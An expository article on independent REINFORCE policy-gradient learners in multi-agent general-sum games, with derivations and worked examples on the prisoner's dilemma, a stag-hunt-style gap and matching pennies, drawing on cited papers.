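# Policy gradient with several learners: why independent REINFORCE agents struggle in general-sum games

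## Background: learning by policy gradient, and games between learners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters that determine the agent's behaviour, often the weights of a neural network, by repeatedly moving them a small step in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods. Williams (1992) coined the name in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* as an acronym for the form of the update, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The theory behind REINFORCE assumes a fixed environment. Researchers also run it with several learners at once, in games where each player's reward depends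 on what every player does, and the results are then much harder to predict.

### One learner in a fixed environment

The usual model of a fixed environment is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with parameters $\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state. When there are few actions, the common choice is a softmax policy, which assigns a number to each action and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The policy is tabular if each state-action pair has its own number.

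An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the record of its states and actions. The return $R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ is the total reward in the episode, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to maximise the expected return $J(\theta)$.

The value $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ onward if it follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy after that. Their difference, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is the advantage, which measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy.

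To improve the policy the agent needs the gradient of $J$. At first sight this looks impossible, because $J$ depends on how likely each trajectory is, and the agent does not know the environment's transition probabilities. An identity from calculus gets round the problem. For any probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ we have $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, and so

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

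The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The environment's terms vanish from the gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the score of the chosen action. It points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the agent can compute it from its own policy. If the agent plays one episode, adds up the scores, and multiplies the sum by the return, it gets an unbiased estimate of the gradient of its expected return.

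It is a very noisy estimate, though, and two refinements help. Both use the fact that the score averages to zero in every state, since $\sum_a \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta=\nabla 1=0$. Rewards that arrived before time $t$ cannot depend on the action at time $t$, so their products with that action's score average to zero as well, and the agent can leave them out. What remains is the reward-to-go, $G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. For the same reason the agent can subtract from $G_t$ any baseline $b(s_t)$ that does not depend on the action:

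$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\big(G_t-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

If the baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, the bracketed term is a noisy estimate of the advantage. The update then raises the probability of actions that did better than usual and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

A small example shows how much a baseline can reduce variance. Suppose a single state has two actions that pay 12 and 10, and a policy with one parameter currently chooses the better action with probability 0.9. (The probability is the logistic function of the parameter, so the score is 0.1 after the better action and −0.9 after the worse one.) The true gradient is 0.18. Without a baseline, the estimate is 1.2 after the better action and −9 after the worse one, which gives the correct average but a variance of 9.36. Subtracting the policy's value, 11.8,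 from the return changes the two estimates to 0.02 and 1.62, with the same average and a variance of 0.23. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the optimal constant baseline, an average of the return weighted by the squared length of the score. In this example it is 10.2, and the estimate is then exactly 0.18 whichever action the agent takes. The value is still a common choice, and it is close to optimal when the length of the score varies little between actions.

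Averaging over more episodes also reduces the noise. The course notes *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* include an experiment on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the maximum return is 500. REINFORCE with one episode per update had not found a good policy after 2,000 episodes, while a version that averaged 20 episodes per update got close to the maximum. The extra episodes can also be used to compute the baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes a method popular in language-model training, which samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the mean reward of the others. This adds no bias because the other responses are independent of the one being scored. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, including that response, only shrinks the estimate by a constant factor.

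In a fixed environment, each REINFORCE estimate is unbiased, and gradient ascent with suitably small steps converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that for tabular softmax policies, gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy even though $J$ is not concave, provided the gradients are exact and the start distribution covers every state.

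That theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) adds a rate, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the constant in front can be enormous. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) covers environments in which the method needs exponential time or worse to make real progress. The trouble is visible in the tabular gradient, where the component for an action is proportional to

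$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a).$$

When an agent has almost stopped taking the best action, the policy gradient does very little to make that action more likely again. Sampling noise can also lead an agent to settle on a worse action. Williams discusses a simple two-action relative of REINFORCE that always ends up committed to a single action. Although its average step always favours the better action, it has some chance of committing to the worse one.

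All of these results treat $J$ as a fixed function of $\theta$. Williams stated explicitly that the environment must draw its inputs and rewards from distributions that do not change over time, because otherwise the expected reward depends on time and history as well as on the parameters. A second learner violates this condition because it is part of the first learner's environment and changes its policy in response to what the first learner does. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, criticize standard methods for treating the other agent as a static part of the environment.

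### Games between learners

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several players. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. There is a set of states, and in each state every player $i$ chooses an action at the same time. The joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$ determines each player's reward $r^i(s,\mathbf{a})$ and the probabilities of the next state. Every player has its own policy and its own expected return

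$$J^i(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n),$$

which depends on all the policies together. Value, action value and advantage carry over with an index for the player, except that the action value now takes the joint action as its argument. The other agents in the game are a player's co-players, whether they are rivals or partners.

The simplest case is a one-shot game, which has one state and one round and can be written as a payoff table. If the players repeat it and can remember the previous round, the repeated game is also a Markov game, whose state is the last joint action.

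Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. In a shared-reward game all players receive the same reward. REINFORCE was introduced in this setting, since the network in Williams's paper consists of many units that each learn from the same reward signal. The units can be treated as one learner because they all perform gradient ascent on the same function. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. Most of the difficulties come from general-sum games that are neither zero-sum nor shared-reward, sometimes called mixed-motive games.

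With rewards that differ, "optimal" no longer has an obvious meaning, and game theory offers equilibrium in its place. Fix the co-players' policies, written $\pi^{-i}$. A policy that maximises player $i$'s return against them is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so that for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\tilde\pi^i$

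$$J^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\le J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

The equilibrium is strict if every such change lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, so that "$\le$" becomes "$<$". In a one-shot game, a strict equilibrium cannot involve randomising, because a player that mixes two actions in equilibrium must earn the same from both and could drop either one without earning less.

Being an equilibrium is only a weak reason to recommend a set of policies. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, stress that a game can have many Nash equilibria and that some can be arbitrarily bad for the players. The definition also concerns only policies that are already in place, so it doesn't settle whether learners that adjust a little at a time will ever reach an equilibrium, or which one.

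A bad equilibrium does the most harm in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when everyone does. Piche and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which crawlers gathering training data for language models all downloaded from small code-hosting websites at once. The combined traffic knocked some of the sites offline, so the crawlers couldn't download from them either.

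### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player social dilemma. In the version here, when a player cooperates, it loses $c=1$ and its co-player gains $b=2$. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

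Suppose the row player cooperates with probability $p$ and the co-player with probability $q$. The row player's expected payoff is then $2q-p$. Its own cooperation lowers this payoff and the co-player's raises it, so defection is the best response to any $q$, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The equilibrium is strict because a player that starts cooperating alone drops from 0 to −1. Both players would prefer the top-left cell, where each gets 1, but from there either can get 2 by defecting alone.

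Several papers use this same game with a constant added to every payoff. Foerster and colleagues subtract 2, so mutual defection earns −2 in their results and mutual cooperation −1. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) give a general table that, when $b=2$ and $c=1$, adds 1 to every payoff here. Like a baseline, the constant changes neither the equilibria nor the expected gradient. It does change the noise for a learner that has no baseline of its own, and Russell and colleagues set their baseline to zero. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) instead halve both parameters, to $b=1$ and $c=1/2$. This halves the gradient, which changes the average step as much as halving the learning rate would.

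Piche and colleagues use payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Adding a constant or rescaling cannot turn these into the table above, because defecting in their game gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, whereas in the table it gains 1 either way.

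## The policy gradient with several learners, worked on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

### One player's gradient

In a Markov game each player $i$ has its own parameters $\theta^i$ and draws its action from its own policy $\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$, without seeing what the others are about to do. Given the state, the probability of a joint action is therefore the product of the players' separate probabilities. With $\rho$ for the distribution of the first state and $P$ for the transition probabilities, a trajectory has probability

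$$p(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_t\Big[\prod_{j=1}^n\pi^j(a^j_t\mid s_t)\Big]P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf a_t).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and most of that sum does not contain $\theta^i$. The transition probabilities drop out of the gradient, as they did for a single learner, and so do the log-probabilities of all the co-players' actions. What remains is

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n)}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(G^i_t-b^i(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

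where $G^i_t$ is player $i$'s own reward-to-go and $b^i$ its own baseline.

The formula is almost the same as with one learner. Player $i$ can compute its score from its own policy, without knowing how its co-players choose their actions or even how many there are. The co-players enter through the expectation, because their policies help determine which trajectories occur and therefore which returns are averaged.

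*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) instead derives a policy gradient for Markov games by differentiating the Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that follow it. This derivation also uses the fact that the rewards, the transitions and the co-players' policies do not depend on $\theta^i$.

That fact no longer holds when one network plays both sides. Changing the shared parameters then changes the co-player too, so the full derivative of $J^i$ also contains the co-player's score. Self-play training normally omits this extra term and treats the other copy as fixed. It has to do so in a symmetric zero-sum game, because an agent's expected return against its own copy is always zero, which makes the full derivative zero too.

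*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves that if all players receive the same reward and learn simultaneously, each following the gradient for its own policy, their combined update is exactly the one a single learner controlling all of them would make. The players don't need to know each other's choices. When rewards differ, the co-players' terms still drop out of each player's scores, but each player multiplies its scores by a different return, so the combined update may not be the gradient of any function.

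### The induced decision problem

Suppose the co-players' policies stay fixed. Player $i$ then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the co-players are one more source of randomness. Its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over what they do:

$$\bar r^i(s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\,r^i(s,a^i,a^{-i}),$$

$$\bar P^i(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i}).$$

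This is player $i$'s induced decision problem. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) uses the name "averaged" Markov decision process and proves that the averaged action values obey the usual single-agent recursion,

$$\bar Q^i(s,a^i)=\bar r^i(s,a^i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P^i(s'\mid s,a^i)\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s')\,\bar Q^i(s',b).$$

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) uses the same construction and indexes it by episode, because the problem changes when the co-players' policies change.

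As long as the co-players keep their policies fixed, the single-agent theory applies. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Settings* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani et al., 2022) proves that in one-shot games with a unique best response, the average motion of a softmax learner converges to that response, with a shortfall that shrinks like $1/t$. With three or more actions, some starting policies first drift towards a worse action, but a policy that starts with equal probabilities never does.

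The trouble begins when the co-players move, and the gradient itself shows where. For a tabular softmax policy it is

$$\frac{\partial J^i}{\partial\theta^i_{s,a^i}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\;\bar A^i(s,a^i),$$

where $\bar A^i(s,a^i)=\bar Q^i(s,a^i)-V^i(s)$ is the averaged advantage and $d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ is the discounted share of time that play spends in state $s$. Only $\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$ belongs to player $i$ alone. The share $d(s)$ depends on everyone's policy, because everyone's actions steer the transitions. The advantage depends on the co-players through $\bar r^i$ and $\bar P^i$, and again through all the later states in which they will act.

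A small investment game in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) shows that a co-player can reverse an advantage without changing any immediate reward. The game has two players and two states, low and high. Each player receives 1 per step in the high state and 0 in the low state, and loses 1/2 whenever it invests. From the low state, the probability of moving to the high state is the number of investors divided by three. From the high state, the probability of staying there is 3/4 whatever the players do, so investing there is a waste. The discount factor is 4/5.

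Player $i$'s reward depends only on the state and its own action, so $\bar r^i$ is the same for every co-player policy, but the transitions depend on what the co-player does. If the co-player invests in the low state with probability $y$, player $i$'s own investment raises the chance of reaching the high state from $y/3$ to $(1+y)/3$. For a player whose current policy is never to invest, investing is better than not investing by 1/6 if the co-player never invests and worse by 1/10 if the co-player always invests, with the sign changing at $y=1/2$. The co-player's investment makes the low state easier to leave, so the player gains less by investing to leave it sooner. The co-player's policy also affects which states are visited, since play that starts in the low state stays there forever if nobody invests.

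### What still holds, and what fails

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, prove that with $N$ players, each player's REINFORCE estimate is an unbiased estimate of its own policy gradient at the policies everyone used in that episode. They also bound its variance by $24A_i/(\kappa_i\zeta^4)$, where $A_i$ is the player's number of actions, $\kappa_i$ is the smallest probability it gives to any of them, and $\zeta$ is the smallest chance that the game ends after a given round. The co-players' policies do not appear in the bound. The bound grows without limit as the player nears a deterministic policy, because the paper uses the action probabilities as the parameters, which makes the score of a rare action very large. Mixing in a little random exploration keeps the variance finite but adds a small bias. A softmax policy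 doesn't have this problem, since its score never exceeds $\sqrt2$ in length.

Unbiased estimates are enough for a modest guarantee in every finite Markov game. D'Andrea and Light study an episodic method close to REINFORCE, in which each player sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. They prove that each player's average regret for not always taking some fixed action in a given state shrinks to zero, at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes. This regret values each visit to the state using the policies in force at the time. The guarantee does not require the policies to converge or to be good for the players, so permanent mutual defection satisfies it.

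The theorems do not guarantee a fixed target. The 2025 paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes non-stationarity in its simplest form, where an agent's expected return can change because other agents update their policies, even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. Each REINFORCE estimate is correct for the current decision problem, but the next round of updates will change that problem.

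This makes old data risky to reuse. A single learner in a fixed environment can reuse episodes from an earlier version of its policy if it reweights them by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which it can compute. With several learners, the exact weight also includes that ratio for every co-player, and an independent learner doesn't know its co-players' policies, past or present. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that this makes replaying stored experience more dangerous with several agents than with one. As a partial remedy, it describes storing a "fingerprint" with each transition, such as the training iteration or the exploration rate, so that the learner can tell roughly what stage of training the data came from.

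There is also something that fresh data cannot repair. The policy gradient is a partial derivative: it moves $\theta^i$ and holds the co-players' parameters still. In training, however, the co-players compute their next step from episodes in which player $i$ took part,

$$\theta^j_{k+1}=\theta^j_k+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^j}J^j(\theta^1_k,\dots,\theta^n_k),$$

and $\theta^i_k$ is among the arguments on the right. Player $i$'s behaviour today thus shifts the policies it will meet tomorrow. To first order the consequence for its own return is a product, of how far the co-player's step shifts when $\theta^i$ changes and how much player $i$'s return depends on the co-player's policy. Independent REINFORCE contains no such term. Meulemans and colleagues call learners of this kind naive, and a later section covers methods that add the missing term.

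The same influence makes hindsight ambiguous. D'Andrea and Light point out that we cannot tell from the record of play what player $i$ would have earned over the whole of training with another policy. A different policy would have led to different states and different data for everyone, and the co-players would have learned something else.

### Two players with two actions

With two players and two actions each, all of this fits in one line of algebra. Let $r_{11},r_{12},r_{21},r_{22}$ be a player's payoffs, where the first index is its own action and the second is the co-player's. Let $x$ be the player's probability of its first action and $y$ the co-player's. The first action then earns $r_{11}y+r_{12}(1-y)$ on average, and the second earns $r_{21}y+r_{22}(1-y)$. The difference between them is the advantage gap

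$$g(y)=u\,y-(r_{22}-r_{12}),\qquad u=(r_{11}+r_{22})-(r_{21}+r_{12}).$$

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) gives the formula. When a player adjusts $x$ directly, the gradient is the gap, $g(y)$. When a player has one logit parameter $\theta$ and $x$ is the logistic function of $\theta$, the gradient is $x(1-x)\,g(y)$. The factor $x(1-x)$ is positive, so it changes only the speed of learning, and the sign of the gap determines whether $x$ rises or falls.

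The interaction coefficient $u$ is the slope of the gap, so it measures how much the benefit of choosing the first action over the second depends on what the co-player does. The co-player's policy has no effect on the gap when $u$ is zero, but when $u$ is large, a modest change in that policy can turn a good action into a bad one.

A large $u$ causes problems for critics, the learned value estimates (often a second neural network) that actor-critic methods use to judge actions with less noise than raw returns. *BRACE* (2026) analyses a single-agent setting where data collection lags several versions behind the policy. It proves that a critic fitted to this old data converges to the value of the old policy, while the update needs the value of the current one. With several learners, the same mismatch appears even if the player's own policy has not changed, because the co-players' old policies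 also shaped the old data.

Take payoffs for which $u=4$ and $r_{22}-r_{12}=3$, as in the stag hunt of a later section. The gap is

$$g(y)=4y-3.$$

A critic fitted while the co-player played its first action with probability 0.8 estimates the gap as $+0.2$. Suppose the co-player then drifts to 0.7. The true gap is now $-0.2$, so a player that uses the critic's estimate takes steps of the right size but in the wrong direction. More data from before the drift would only make the estimate of the old gap more precise. Even a drift to 0.76, which doesn't change the sign, shrinks the true gap to 0.04 and makes the critic's estimate five times too large.

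The harm a stale critic does depends on how the learner uses it. In plain REINFORCE with a state-value baseline, a stale critic adds variance but does not bias the gradient estimate, because the baseline may be any function of the state. Bias enters when the critic's action values replace the return, or when the learner adds the critic's value of the next state to the latest reward instead of waiting for the rest of the episode.

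A critic can keep up with changing policies if it learns faster than they change. D'Andrea and Light prove this for players who observe each other's actions but not each other's policies. At the $n$th update of an entry, the critic's step size is proportional to $n^{-b}$ and the policy's to $n^{-c}$, with $1/2<b<c<1$, so the policy's steps shrink faster. The proof divides play into blocks long enough for the critic to reduce its error by a fixed fraction, but short enough that the policies hardly change. The critic's error then tends to zero with probability one, even if the policies never converge.

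The finite-time version of that theorem guarantees only slow convergence. Its upper bound on the average error over $T$ steps shrinks like $T^{-r}$, where $r$ must stay below $1/(2N(d+1)+4)$ for $N$ players and a game in which getting from one state to another can take $d$ transitions. For two players and two states the limit is 1/12, so halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as many steps, and the limit falls with every additional player. Critics may do much better than this bound in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

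### The joint update field

So far each player's gradient has stood alone. To see where the players go together, stack the gradients into one vector,

$$F(\theta)=\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}J^1,\;\dots,\;\nabla_{\theta^n}J^n\big).$$

This is the joint update field, which gives the direction in which the whole group moves at every combination of policies. Its derivative is the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row $\alpha$ and column $\beta$ is the rate at which component $\alpha$ of $F$ changes with parameter $\beta$. The diagonal blocks describe how each player's gradient responds to its own policy, while the off-diagonal blocks measure non-stationarity directly because they describe how that gradient responds to the co-players' policies.

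For two players who adjust $x$ and $y$ themselves, with interaction coefficients $u$ and $u'$, the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&u\\u'&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With logit parameters the off-diagonal entries become $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ times $u$ and $u'$, and the diagonal entries are no longer zero in general.

A single learner climbs one function, its expected return. A group of learners does the same only if $F$ is the gradient of some function $\phi$ of all their parameters. In that case, the Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of $\phi$, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. An asymmetric Jacobian therefore rules out any such $\phi$. In the two-action case, symmetry means $u=u'$, so each player's gap must react to the other's policy in the same way.

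In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) call a game with a symmetric Jacobian a "potential game" and observe that there is no reason to expect a game to be one. *Gradient play in stochastic games* identifies the lack of a common function as a major difficulty in proving that policy gradient converges in general Markov games.

If the learners follow $F=\nabla\phi$ in very small steps, $\phi$ rises at the rate $\|\nabla\phi\|^2$ until the gradient vanishes, so they can never revisit a point they have left. Without such a $\phi$ they may revisit earlier points, and when $u$ and $u'$ have opposite signs they can circle indefinitely, as the next section shows. Progress also becomes hard to measure, since a player's return may fall either because it is learning badly or because its co-player is learning well.

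The common function exists if neither player's gradient depends on the other player's parameter, or if the dependence is symmetric. The players' interests need not agree. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, one player controls $x$ and minimises $x^2+y^2$, while the other controls $y$ and minimises $-(x^2+y^2)$, where $x$ and $y$ are arbitrary numbers rather than probabilities. Whatever one player gains the other loses, yet each player's gradient contains only its own number, so the Jacobian is diagonal and the common function exists. The prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here is a similar case.

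### The prisoner's dilemma by hand

In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2. Cooperation is the first action, and each player has one logit parameter, set so that the player cooperates with probability $x=0.5$. The score is $1-x=+0.5$ after cooperating and $-x=-0.5$ after defecting. The four outcomes are equally likely, and without a baseline each gives one possible REINFORCE estimate for the row player.

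| Player | Co-player | Payoff | Score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| cooperates | defects | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| defects | defects | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The mean is $-0.25$, so on average the player learns to cooperate less. A single estimate can point the other way, as in the first row, where a round of mutual cooperation pushes the player towards more cooperation. The direction of that push depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from every payoff, as Foerster and colleagues do, changes the estimates to $-0.5$, $-1.5$, $0$ and $+1$, in the same order. Mutual cooperation now discourages cooperation, and mutual defection encourages it. The mean is still $-0.25$, but the variance rises from 0.31 to 0.81.

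A baseline equal to the player's value, here 0.5, lowers the variance of the original estimates to 0.25. The remaining noise comes entirely from the co-player's coin flip. Because the two players choose independently, the baseline could also depend on the co-player's action, and every estimate would then be exactly $-0.25$. Critics that see all actions, covered in a later section, reduce variance in this way.

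The gap formula gives the same answer without sampling. The payoffs are $r_{11}=1$, $r_{12}=-1$, $r_{21}=2$ and $r_{22}=0$, so

$$u=(1+0)-(2-1)=0,\qquad g(y)=0\cdot y-(0+1)=-1.$$

Cooperating is worse than defecting by 1, whatever the co-player does. The gradient is $-x(1-x)$, which is $-0.25$ at $x=1/2$.

Learning therefore leads to defection from every starting point with $0<x<1$. If the player follows the average gradient in small steps at a learning rate of 0.1, its probability of cooperating falls from 50% to 10% in about 130 updates. It takes about 1,100 updates to reach 1% and about 10,000 to reach 0.1%, because the factor $x(1-x)$ shrinks as cooperation becomes rare. High initial cooperation only delays this outcome. Two learners who start at 99% take about 1,100 updates to fall to 50%, and cooperation does not sustain itself at any point along the way.

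Russell and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a population of REINFORCE learners. The average dynamics lead to pure defection whether the learners are matched at random or have permanent partners. Singh and colleagues show more generally that when players adjust their probabilities directly, a player with $u=0$ has a constant gradient. In the typical case, where the constant gap is nonzero, that player moves to one of its two pure actions. Its co-player's gradient is then constant too, and the pair ends up at a Nash equilibrium.

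The co-player's policy affects the player's average return, $2y-x$, but not the difference in value between cooperating and defecting. When $y$ falls from 1/2 to 0, the value of cooperating drops from 0 to −1 and the value of defecting drops from 1 to 0. A stale critic would therefore overrate both actions equally and still get the difference right. Non-stationarity is not what drives the learner towards defection, since the same thing would happen if the co-player were frozen at full cooperation. The co-player would then end up with −1 per round.

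Selfish outcomes and non-stationarity are therefore separate problems. This form of the prisoner's dilemma has only the first, while in the game with gap $4y-3$ the sign of the advantage can flip even when both players prefer the same outcome. Meulemans and colleagues give two main reasons why independent learning goes wrong in general-sum games: non-stationarity and the difficulty of reaching a good equilibrium among many. Neither applies to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because its advantage gap is constant and it has only one equilibrium, which REINFORCE finds reliably. The learning algorithm works as intended, and the bad outcome arises because each player maximises only its own reward.

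Whether the gap is constant depends on the payoffs. In the version that Piche and colleagues use, $u$ is $-1$ and the gap is $-1-y$, so the co-player's learning changes the size of the gap but never its sign. That game is non-stationary, but the only effect is that the temptation to defect weakens somewhat as the co-player cooperates less.

Back in the simpler game, the joint update field for players who adjust their probabilities directly is $F=(-1,-1)$ everywhere inside the square of possible policies. Its Jacobian is zero and hence symmetric, so a common function exists: $\phi=-(x+y)$. The players' total payoff is

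$$(2y-x)+(2x-y)=x+y,$$

which is exactly $-\phi$. The two learners, each improving its own payoff, jointly perform steepest descent on their combined payoff. A potential function guarantees that learners climb something together, but it needn't be anything they would want to climb.

The reason is that each player's policy gradient omits the effect of its actions on the other's payoff. If player 1 raises its probability of cooperating by a small amount, its own payoff falls by that amount and its co-player's rises by twice that amount. Player 1's gradient contains the $-1$ but not the $+2$, because $J^1$ does not include the co-player's payoff. If both players were rewarded with the sum of the two payoffs, the gap would be $+1$, the average estimate at the halfway point would be $+0.25$, and the same algorithm would lead to full cooperation. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov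 games* considers agents that maximise a weighted sum of all players' values. For an agent that gives weight 1 to its own payoff and $w$ to its co-player's, the gap here is $2w-1$, so it learns to cooperate when $w$ exceeds one half.

This missing $+2$ is different from the other effect that independent learners leave out, their influence on what co-players learn. In the one-shot game that influence is zero. Player 2's gradient is $-y(1-y)$, which does not contain $x$, so nothing player 1 does changes the direction or the average size of player 2's next step. A player that fully accounted for its co-player's learning but cared only about its own payoff would still defect.

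## Matching pennies: learners that circle the equilibrium

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the advantage gap has the same sign whatever the co-player does, so learning favors the same action throughout. Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which the favored action depends on the co-player's policy. Each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from its co-player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

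| | Co-player shows heads | Co-player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' probabilities of showing heads. The gap formula gives

$$g_{\text{row}}(y)=4y-2,\qquad g_{\text{co}}(x)=2-4x,$$

so the interaction coefficients are $u=4$ and $u'=-4$. The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=1/2$, where both gaps are zero.

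### Circling outward

When both players show heads more than half the time, the row player gains by showing heads more often and the co-player by showing heads less often, so $x$ rises and $y$ falls. Once $y$ drops below one half, the row player's advantage changes sign and $x$ falls as well. When $x$ also drops below one half, the co-player's advantage changes sign and $y$ rises again. Once $y$ rises above one half, $x$ starts to rise too, and the pair eventually returns to where it began. If the players adjust their probabilities directly, in infinitely small steps, the path is a circle around the equilibrium.

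With steps of finite size the circle doesn't close. Write $a=x-1/2$ and $b=y-1/2$ for the distances from one half. One simultaneous step of size $\eta$ gives

$$a'=a+4\eta b,\qquad b'=b-4\eta a,\qquad a'^2+b'^2=(1+16\eta^2)(a^2+b^2).$$

A step size of 0.1 moves the pair of policies about 7.7% further from the equilibrium with each update. From a starting distance of 0.1, the pair hits the edge of the square of possible policies within about 25 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift without stopping it: at a step size of 0.01, a full turn around the equilibrium takes about 157 steps and leaves the pair 13% further out.

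Softmax learners behave similarly. If each player has one logit parameter and follows its exact gradient in infinitely small steps, the quantity

$$\frac{1}{x(1-x)}+\frac{1}{y(1-y)}$$

stays constant, so the pair travels round a closed loop. The loops are convex curves in the logits, and every finite step runs along a tangent, which takes the pair to a larger loop. Sampling noise pushes the pair outward too, on average. It also stops REINFORCE learners from resting at the equilibrium. There the payoff is 1 or −1 and the score is 0.5 or −0.5, so every single estimate is 0.5 or −0.5, although the average is zero. A value baseline doesn't help, because the value is already zero.

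### The theorem for two players with two actions

Singh and colleagues analyzed exact gradient ascent in games with two players and two actions each. They proved that, with infinitely small steps, either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the players' average payoffs converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are $\pm\sqrt{uu'}$, so there are three cases, depending on whether $uu'$ is positive, negative or zero.

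- **$uu'=0$.** At least one player's gap is constant. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the pair ends up at an equilibrium on the edge of the square.
- **$uu'>0$.** The eigenvalues are real, and the point where both gaps vanish is a saddle, which attracts along one line and repels along another. From almost every start, the pair ends up at an equilibrium on the edge, usually a corner where both players have stopped randomising.
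- **$uu'<0$.** The eigenvalues are imaginary, and the unconstrained paths are ellipses around the point where both gaps vanish. If that point lies outside the square or on its edge, the pair still settles at an equilibrium on the edge. If it lies inside, as in matching pennies, the pair circles it forever unless it starts exactly there.

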